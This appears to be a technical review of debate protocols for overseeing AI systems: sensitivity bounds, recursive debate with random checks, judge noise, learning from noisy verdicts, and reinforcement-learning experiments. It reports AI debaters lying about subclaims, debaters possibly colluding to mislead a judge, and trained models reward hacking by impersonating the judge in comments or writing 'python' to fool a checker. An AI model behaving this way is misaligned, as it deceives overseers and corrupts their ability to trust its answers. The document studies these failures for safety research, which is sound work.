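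In the main example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper and claims that a statistical assumption in it is justified. People would believe this if a majority of published papers were correct and supported the assumption. A therefore makes one subclaim per paper, and says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If at most half do, A must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. B doesn't need an opinion about any of the papers and draws at random one that A counts as supporting. The chance that A lied about it is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

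### Fractional block sensitivity

The reciprocal of that chance, 4, is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, ρ. The measure comes from query complexity, which studies how few bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Suppose a fixed rule combines the answers to q subclaims, and A has given a list of answers. A set S of these answers is sensitive if reversing all of them at once changes the result. To find ρ, give each sensitive set a weight w_S of at least 0, and

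maximize Σ w_S, where for every subclaim i, the weights of the sets that contain i add up to at most 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, a 2016 paper on query complexity, describes this as packing, with the weights as fractions of sets that have to fit together without overloading any element. An argument is fragile if many small sensitive sets fit.

This problem is a linear program, so it has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual puts a weight tᵢ of at least 0 on each subclaim, and asks to

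minimize Σ tᵢ, where for every sensitive set S, the weights of the subclaims in S add up to at least 1.

The dual weights tᵢ add up to ρ, so B can draw subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, so the drawn subclaim belongs to any given sensitive set with probability at least 1/ρ.

| A's answers | Smallest sensitive set | Dual weights | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
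| Two thirds of n papers support the claim | n/6 supporting papers | 6/n on each supporting paper | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | One supporting paper | 1 on each supporting paper | 50 |
| All n items on a checklist hold | One item | 1 on each item | n |

Packings with the same totals confirm these values. For the checklist, a weight of 1 on each item gives a total of n. For the vote, every group of n/6 supporting papers gets the same weight, chosen so that the weights of the groups containing any one supporting paper add up to 1. The total is then 2n/3 divided by n/6, or 4.

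In the July 2026 revision of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this ρ is the same number as in their stability condition. An estimator that may assign each subclaim a probability of at most ε of being wrong does the most damage by assigning probability ε·w_S to the event that exactly the answers in S are wrong. It then assigns the main claim a probability of ερ of being wrong.

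Error-tolerant computations also have low sensitivity. Suppose M asks ℓ questions and is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. Every sensitive set then contains more than εℓ answers. Li and colleagues put a weight of 1/(εℓ) on each answer, which gives every sensitive set a total weight of more than 1. The ℓ weights add up to 1/ε, so ρ is at most 1/ε. For example, a computation that tolerates errors in 5% of its answers has a ρ of at most 20.

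The reverse doesn't hold, because B may weight the answers unevenly. If A says a contract fails because of one bad clause, B puts all the weight on that clause, and ρ is 1. But reversing that one answer changes the verdict, so the computation is barely robust. Uneven weights also help with votes. If A lies about 17 of the 66 papers it counts as supporting, checking one paper at random from all 99 finds a lie 17% of the time, while drawing from only the 66, as B does, finds one 26% of the time. But the single-AI protocols of Chen and colleagues handle computations that don't come as a tree of claims, so neither approach replaces the other.

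### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the depth d and a limit on ρ. A then says whether the main claim is true, and each of the d levels has three steps:

1. A splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If these answers don't combine to A's answer to the current claim, A loses.
2. B solves the dual problem for A's answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit, A loses.
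3. B draws a subclaim according to the dual weights, and this becomes the current claim.

After d levels, the judge asks a human about the last subclaim. A wins if the human agrees with A's answer.

In step 2, B can support an objection with a packing whose weights total more than the limit. The dual problem has one condition per sensitive set, and 99 papers have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets, so it could be difficult to solve. But for votes and checklists, symmetry gives the weights immediately.

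An honest A wins every debate, whatever B does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and keep every split within the limit. It doesn't have to write out the whole tree. With 99 subclaims per split and five levels, A answers 495 subclaims in each debate.

The argument against a dishonest A is short. Suppose A's answer to the main claim is false. A's answers to the subclaims combine to this false answer, but the correct answers would combine to the true one. A must therefore have lied about at least one subclaim. The set of all A's lies is also sensitive, because reversing them turns A's list into the correct one and changes the result. B's draw lands in this set with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, A has to defend another false claim one level down, where the same argument applies. A is therefore still defending a false claim at the bottom with probability at least

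1/ρ · 1/ρ · … · 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ,

and the human then contradicts it. If A tries to escape by proposing a split that is too sensitive, it loses sooner.

This guarantee covers each individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters whatever the opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate a good B has to adapt to one particular A. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

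### How many debates it takes

With ρ = 4 and five levels, a liar may lose only one debate in 4⁵ = 1,024. The chance that a single debate gives the wrong verdict on a false claim can therefore rise from 75% at depth one to 99.9% at depth five.

Repeating the debate solves this as long as the judge makes no mistakes. An honest A never loses, so a single loss proves that A lied. The user can hold many debates about the same claim and reject the claim the first time A loses. This exposes a liar with a probability of at least 63% within 1,024 debates and at least 99% within 4,714.

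Checking the whole tree instead would mean checking 99⁵ claims at the bottom, about 9.5 billion, because there are five levels and each split produces 99 subclaims. The 4,714 debates require one human answer each. The number of debates depends on ρ and hardly at all on the number of papers, because a two-thirds majority has a sensitivity of about 4 whether A cites 99 papers or 9,999.

The saving depends on the kind of argument. If A may use 50-of-99 majorities at every level, the number of debates rises to 50⁵, or 312.5 million. If every level is a checklist of 99 items, ρ is 99, and 99⁵ is the size of the whole tree, so random draws save nothing. They also save nothing in the halving method from 2018, where each claim about a stretch of a simulation splits into claims about its two halves. Both must hold, so ρ is 2. A simulation of a million steps takes about 20 levels, so it needs 2²⁰,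 or about a million, debates.

An argument needs fewer debates when only some of its levels are fragile. The proof multiplies one factor per level, so it also works with a different limit at each level. For example, one checklist of 100 items above four levels of two-thirds votes would take 100 · 4⁴ = 25,600 debates. A developer could therefore allow one fragile step in a long argument, and only that step's factor would increase.

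Other debate protocols avoid this problem by relying on a B that knows where the lie is. In the 2018 halving method, B points to the false half each time, so one debate is enough. The 2023 protocol's guarantee doesn't depend on length, because B finds the wrong step itself. Li and colleagues point out that the 2023 approach would also need only one human answer for a tree of subclaims. But the debaters would have to work through the entire tree, which has 9.5 billion bottom claims in the example. In their February 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that with all-powerful debaters, a judge has to read only about 20 bits when the input is a million bits long. They leave open how much this number would rise for debaters with limited computing power, or for questions that depend on human judgment.

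### Why a cleverer protocol can't do better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can beat ρᵈ by much if it treats human judgment as a black box. To prove this, they merge B and the judge into a single checker and make its task easier by letting it see the complete tree of claims from the start, exchange any messages with A, and choose each question to the oracle based on earlier answers. The checker may ask at most m questions.

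The proof compares two worlds. People answer some of the bottom questions differently in the two worlds, and this changes whether the main claim is true. The checker can tell the worlds apart only by asking a question on which they differ, so an adversary looks for differences on questions that the checker rarely asks.

When sensitivity is high, there are always places the checker rarely examines. No matter how the checker divides its attention among the subclaims of one split, some sensitive set gets at most a 1/ρ share, because otherwise the packing would use more attention than the checker has. The adversary picks such a set at the top, then another below each of its members, and so on to the bottom. Flipping the answers to the resulting set of bottom questions reverses the main claim, and the set gets at most a ρ⁻ᵈ share of the checker's attention.

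The checker's chance of accepting the claim therefore differs between the two worlds by at most mρ⁻ᵈ. If it is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both, then

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, five levels and an error of 1%, this is at least 1,004 questions. The protocol uses 4,714 debates, less than five times that number.

In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan had already studied how sensitivity multiplies when one rule feeds into another. According to Li and colleagues, their results give the same ρᵈ barrier when the bottom questions are independent. The new proof applies this barrier to a checker that talks to an AI.

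The bound holds only if all the bottom questions are different, because a checklist that asks one question 100 times depends on a single answer. The count m includes B's own questions to the oracle, which in practice are B's predictions of human answers, so m is not a lower bound on the work people do. B can predict billions of answers and still leave the judge with only one question to ask.

B might also use knowledge that a black box hides. If B could recognize suspicious subclaims well enough to pick a false one half of the time at each level, five levels would take about 2⁵ = 32 debates instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could exploit B's ability to solve the same problems as A. They doubt that the strongest classical methods for checking computations will help, because these would require something like the source code of human judgment.

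### What a small error rate does

Li and colleagues assume that the oracle has one fixed answer per question and that the judge always receives it. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, adds noise to their protocol.

Let η now be the judge's highest error probability on any bottom question. An honest A can lose a debate with probability up to η. A liar may lose with probability as low as ρ⁻ᵈ(1 − η), since the debate has to reach a lie and the judge has to recognize it. For the protocol to guarantee that liars lose more often than honest debaters, η has to be below about ρ⁻ᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that limit is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

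A judge who is right 99% of the time is far from accurate enough. Over 1,024 debates about a true claim, an honest A would lose about ten times on average, and its chance of never losing would be about one in 30,000. A user who rejected a claim at the first loss would therefore reject almost every true claim.

The user could instead count A's losses and check whether there are more than judge error would explain. If the judge's error rate were exactly 1% on every question, an honest A would lose 1% of debates and a lying A at least 1.096%. Telling these rates apart with 99% reliability takes about 245,000 debates. The user would also need to know the judge's error rate to within much less than 0.1 percentage points.

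In reality, error rates differ between questions. Li and colleagues let B make the draw in step 3, so a dishonest B could steer toward questions that confuse people. Without noise, this would be harmless, because an honest A wins whichever subclaim B picks. Anyone can calculate the dual weights, so a developer can prevent the steering by drawing the subclaim with public random numbers.

A's own mistakes have the same effect as the judge's. If each draw has a 0.02% chance of landing on a subclaim that an honest A has answered wrongly, five draws add up to 0.1%. The theorem on prover-estimator debate has a similar requirement. To limit A's wrong answers to a fraction 5ε of questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that A can answer every subclaim on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and they assume the same for stability. For 5% wrong answers with ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), this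 fraction is one in 409,600.

### Fresh noise is cheap to repair

If the judge's errors are fresh noise, the judge can ask several people at the end of each debate and take the majority vote. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of nine is then wrong about 0.09% of the time, just below the 0.1% limit. The table gives the smallest odd number of people that meets the limit at each depth, for ρ = 4.

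| Depth d | 4ᵈ | Judge's error must be below about | People per question | Error of their majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.6% | 5 | 0.86% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.098% | 9 | 0.089% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.0015% | 17 | 0.0011% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.000095% | 23 | 0.000047% |

Each extra level quadruples the number of debates but requires only two or three more people on the panel, so the panel grows in proportion to the depth, as in prover-estimator debate. This fits the rule that R noisy questions need on the order of log R repetitions each, because if R = ρᵈ, then log R = d log ρ.

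But nine people are only enough to reach the limit. At an error rate of 0.089%, an honest A still has a 60% chance of losing at least one of 1,024 debates. The judge could catch a liar 99% of the time and reject a true claim less than 1% of the time by holding 4,714 debates and asking 21 people at the end of each, which requires about 99,000 human answers.

The judge needs far fewer answers if it asks one person at the end of each debate and consults more people only when that answer goes against A. In that case, it asks 17 others and follows their majority. The first person misses 10% of the lies that reach the bottom, so the judge has to hold 5,238 debates instead of 4,714. But when the claim is true, only one debate in ten needs the larger panel, so the judge collects about 14,100 answers on average. An honest A fails 0.6% of the time.

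This works because the overall test is a checklist, in which A has to win every debate. As with other checklists, the judge needs fewer answers if it decides along the way which ones to double-check. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) prove in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that many other rules don't allow this saving. Call an answer pivotal if flipping it alone would change the result. If a rule has I pivotal answers on average over all possible inputs, computing it from noisy answers takes at least on the order of I log I questions. A checklist has a very small I, because on most inputs several items fail and flipping one answer doesn't change the result.

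### Persistent error is not

A larger panel helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. This is the competence condition in Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between this condition and independence. People who see the same evidence make correlated errors. Their errors become independent only if one holds the evidence fixed, but the competence condition then fails when the evidence is misleading, because people who see it are more often wrong than right.

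In the protocol, everyone on the panel judges the same bottom question, perhaps after reading the same passage. If the question misleads most of them, a larger panel is wrong more often, as with the Reno question. Suppose 0.2% of bottom questions are like this and an honest A always states the truth. As the panel grows, the judge's average error then approaches 0.2%, which is twice the limit for five levels, even if the panel is perfect on all the other questions.

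A could avoid these losses by predicting what people will say, mistakes included, which counts as honesty in a model where human answers define the truth. The votes higher up then have to come out right despite the mistakes, and they can if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose people persistently misjudge a random 10% of bottom questions, and 66 of 99 papers support a claim. People would then judge about 63 papers to be supportive, and the chance that the mistakes reverse the majority is less than one in 50,000.

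Even so, the mistakes reduce the margin. With 63 supporting papers, it takes 14 reversals to change the result, so ρ is 63/14 = 4.5. A developer who set the limit at 4 would reject this split, even though the claim is true and A is honest.

Clustered mistakes are much more dangerous, especially in deeper trees. If every claim that holds has 66 supporting subclaims out of 99, an adversary has to flip 17 of them to reverse it, then 17 below each of those, and so on. This requires flipping 17% of the bottom answers at depth one, but only 17⁵ out of 99⁵, or about 0.015%, at depth five. A single misconception that affected 1.4 million of the 9.5 billion bottom questions could therefore reverse the main claim, if it affected the right ones. No number of debates would reveal this, because A's answers would match the human answers every time.

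Learning theorists face the same limit when a teacher's wrong answers never change. In *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a learner with such a teacher counts as successful if it is right about everything except the questions the teacher refused to answer or got wrong. A debate can't limit the errors to those questions, because its verdict on the main claim depends on many answers at the bottom of the debate.

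## Wrong verdicts during training

The guarantees for single debates assume that the debaters already know how the judge answers, as in the 2023 protocol, which gives them unlimited access to the oracle. A model in training has to learn this from verdicts. A wrong verdict can therefore decide one debate badly and also teach the model something false, which it may apply in later debates.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using online learning, the theory of learners who answer questions one at a time and try to make few mistakes. It counts the wrong answers given while the debaters are still learning what the judge is like. Earlier work, such as *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025), examined how players can learn to play very large games like debate. In those earlier models, the debaters can look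 up good moves, and the answer they settle on is treated as correct.

### Learning about an unknown judge

In each debate in the model, A receives a yes-or-no question from the environment and predicts the answer. After both sides have made a fixed number of arguments, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.

The judge follows a fixed rule that turns a question and a series of arguments into a verdict. For every question, the correct answer is the only one that debater A can get from the judge whatever debater B replies. If the arguments are badly chosen, a debate can end in the other verdict even when the judge applies the rule perfectly. A verdict is therefore imperfect evidence of the correct answer, which the learner never sees.

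The debaters know a class of possible rules that includes the judge's. If they knew which rule it was, they could work out every correct answer and make no mistakes. Lechner and colleagues let A and B cooperate as a single learner that wants its predictions to be correct. The debate learning dimension, written D here, is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when all verdicts are right. As a formula,

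D = sup_P min_q max_h m(h, q).

P is the environment's plan, fixing the next verdict and question for everything the learner might do. Under that plan, the learner's choices determine q, the course the debates take. The maximum runs over every answer function h that fits all the verdicts in q, and m(h, q) is the number of predictions in q that are wrong if h is the truth. Since the learner never finds out which predictions were wrong, its best strategy is to keep a separate tally of mistakes for each h that is still possible.

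D can be large even when there is little to learn. Suppose every debate is about the same question, whether a certain program has a security flaw, and the debaters have 20 possible arguments. If the answer is no, the judge always says no. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, whichever debater makes it. The learner can test two arguments per debate, so it needs ten debates to test them all. During those debates, it can alternate between predicting yes and no, and it will make five mistakes whatever the answer is. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer, so D is 5. The same example with 4D arguments works for any D. A learner told the correct answer after each debate would make at most one mistake.

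### When the judge misses the one telling argument

If the program does have a flaw, but the judge fails to recognize the convincing argument in the one debate where it appears, all ten verdicts are no. The learner then wrongly answers that the program is safe every time the question is asked again.

To rule out a single miss, the learner has to test every argument twice. If up to k verdicts can be wrong, it has to test every argument k + 1 times before a run of "no" verdicts settles the question. A deterministic learner can therefore be forced into at least D(k + 1) mistakes. For k = 100 and D = 5, this is 505 mistakes in about 1,010 debates, so the learner is wrong about half the time even though at most a tenth of the verdicts are wrong.

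Lechner and colleagues use this example to prove that, for some classes, every learner, even a randomized one, makes on the order of kD mistakes. Their stated lower bound of kD − 1/4 is too high by about a factor of two. The proof assumes that yes and no stay equally likely after any run of no verdicts, but each no makes another no slightly more likely. For k = 100 and D = 5, a learner that predicts no until the first yes verdict makes only about 278 mistakes on average against the environment in the proof. Correcting this step gives a lower bound of about D(k + 1)/2, or 253 mistakes, which still grows in proportion to kD.

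They also give a randomized method that works for every class with a finite D. The learner runs 4k copies of the best strategy for error-free verdicts and predicts whatever most copies predict. It then picks one copy at random, uses that copy's arguments in the debate, and shows the verdict to that copy alone. At most k verdicts are wrong, and each can mislead only one copy, so at least 3k copies stay reliable. If the majority prediction is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are reliable, so the learner picks a reliable copy that is wrong with probability at least 1/4. Each reliable copy makes at most D mistakes in the debates it learns from, or 4kD in total, so the majority makes at most 16kD mistakes on average. For k = 100 and D = 5, the method uses 400 copies and makes at most 8,000 mistakes on average.

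### Comparison with ordinary online learning

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction, and k of these labels may be wrong. The counterpart of D is the Littlestone dimension L, the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee when all labels are right. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best randomized learner makes k mistakes plus a number on the order of √(kL) + L. The best deterministic learner makes about 2k mistakes plus similar terms. In both cases, a larger dimension adds to the number of mistakes caused by wrong labels but doesn't multiply it.

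These results count mistakes against the labels the learner sees, including the wrong ones. The number of mistakes measured against the truth can be up to k higher. The table allows for this difference and uses k = 100 throughout. Its figures come from applying a bound with explicit constants from *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz) to classes of 32 and 2⁵⁰ functions.

| Setting | Dimension 5 | Dimension 50 |
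| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online learning, randomized learner | at most 230 | at most 318 |
| Debate learning, hardest class, deterministic learner | at least 505 | at least 5,050 |
| Debate learning, hardest class, any learner | at least 253 | at least 2,525 |
| Debate learning, any class, randomized method | at most 8,000 | at most 80,000 |

If 1% of labels are wrong, an ordinary learner's disagreement with the labels eventually falls to about 1%, whereas a deterministic debate learner with D = 5 can be wrong 5% of the time over any long run when 1% of verdicts are wrong. At this D, the general upper bound is uninformative once more than one verdict in 80 is wrong, because 16kD, where k is the number of wrong verdicts, is then larger than the number of debates.

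Some classes are less sensitive to wrong verdicts. If every argument leads the judge to the correct answer, the verdict is equivalent to a label, and debate learning is ordinary online learning. The lower bound comes from a judge whom only one argument in 20 can convince. Real questions often have several good arguments, which would give the learner more chances to notice a wrong verdict.

The theorems also count wrong verdicts across many debates, so they don't cover how errors build up within one long debate. k can grow without limit if the debates keep returning to a question the judge persistently gets wrong.

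### Random errors that all favor the wrong answer

Example 2 in the paper shows that wrong verdicts can do harm even when their timing is random. The correct answer is either yes for every question or no for every question. Each debater has two possible arguments, so a debate can go four ways. For each question, three of the four lead to the correct answer and one leads to the wrong answer, but the learner doesn't know which one.

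If the debaters pick their arguments at random, the verdict is correct three quarters of the time. The learner predicts whichever answer has won most of the earlier debates. On average it makes fewer than nine mistakes, however long the debates continue.

On average, the correct answer's lead over its rival grows by half a vote per debate. A wrong verdict that turns a vote for the truth into a vote against it reduces that lead by two votes, the average gain from four debates. If this happens in a quarter of debates, the correct answer has no lead.

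Lechner and colleagues construct this situation. The environment picks a third of the debates at random, and in those the judge gives the incorrect answer whatever the arguments are. The judge would have been wrong in a quarter of them anyway, so a quarter of all verdicts change. Each verdict is now equally likely to be right or wrong, so it carries no information about the truth, and any learner is wrong half of the time. Over 300 debates, with 100 corrupted on average, the learner makes 150 mistakes.

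Suppose instead that each verdict flips with probability 1/3, independently of everything else. Some flips now help by correcting verdicts that would have misled the learner. The verdict matches the truth with probability 7/12, so the majority still settles on the correct answer. The same calculation that gives fewer than nine mistakes without flips shows that the learner makes fewer than 73 on average, even if the debates go on forever and thousands of verdicts are wrong.

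Independent errors would also do much less damage in the example with 20 arguments. If 10% of verdicts flip at random, the learner can test each pair of arguments nine times and take the majority. The learner makes about 45 mistakes over these 90 debates and has less than a 1% chance of settling on the wrong answer. The deterministic learner needed 505 mistakes to be safe against 100 chosen errors.

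Lechner and colleagues don't prove a general result for independent errors, but one exists for ordinary online learning. Ben-David and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability at most 1/4, a learner choosing among 32 functions makes at most 26 true mistakes on average, however many labels it sees. *Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) extends this to many other kinds of random noise, provided the labels follow noticeably different distributions depending on which answer is true. Example 2 violates the corresponding condition for verdicts, since its verdicts are coin flips in either case.

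### Cooperating and competing debaters

The bounds above apply to debaters who cooperate, but most debate protocols reward each side for winning. Lechner and colleagues show that rewarding wins alone can fail badly. If A always has an argument that B can't refute, B loses every debate whatever strategy it uses. All of B's strategies are then equally good when judged by their worst-case losses, including one that lets A's false claims pass. In one of their examples, A has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer that B never challenges, and A stays wrong forever.

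They suggest measuring B by its regret, which leaves out the debates B couldn't have won. The number of wrong predictions is then at most A's regret plus B's regret, and in the same example it falls to 1.5 on average.

Even with this measure, competing debaters can be wrong half of the time on a class that cooperating debaters learn with one mistake. The regret standard allows this failure, but competition doesn't force it. In the example, A keeps guessing on a question even though the first verdict reveals the answer. It can do so because its worst-case regret on other questions is just as high. An A that remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and make at most one mistake on that question.

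It is also unclear how to train debaters to cooperate. In the theory, cooperating debaters try to make correct predictions, but a developer who can't check the answers can only reward them based on the judge's verdicts. Two models that share a reward for convincing the judge could earn it by helping each other mislead the judge.

### Evidence from training runs

Experiments on reinforcement learning, which trains a model with a reward for each answer, show a similar difference between random and systematic errors. Most use a single model and an automatic checker, so they are only indirect evidence about debate.

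*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker by J, the share of correct answers it approves minus the share of incorrect answers it approves. In the paper's mathematical model, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above 0. At J = 0 the AI being trained learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Experiments with Python programming tasks showed the same threshold. For the verdicts in Example 2, J is 0 when all the errors favor the wrong answer and 1/6 when a third of the verdicts flip at random.

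Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic and added errors to a perfect checker. Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, learning was also only delayed, because the models switched to another format. But when the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with arbitrary numbers at the end. Their accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the perfect checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies. Few answers contained the word at first, so the initial error rate was little indication of how badly training would go.

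The harmless format errors differ from the missed argument in the theory in that the models had other formats to switch to, while the learner in the example with 20 arguments had only one argument that could reveal the truth.

AI judges in debates also make the more dangerous kind of error, which is approving a wrong answer. In 14 of 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were of this kind.

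In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the average vote was the reward. Averaging did not remove the judge's persistent errors. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit them, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

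Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's accuracy much more stable. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.
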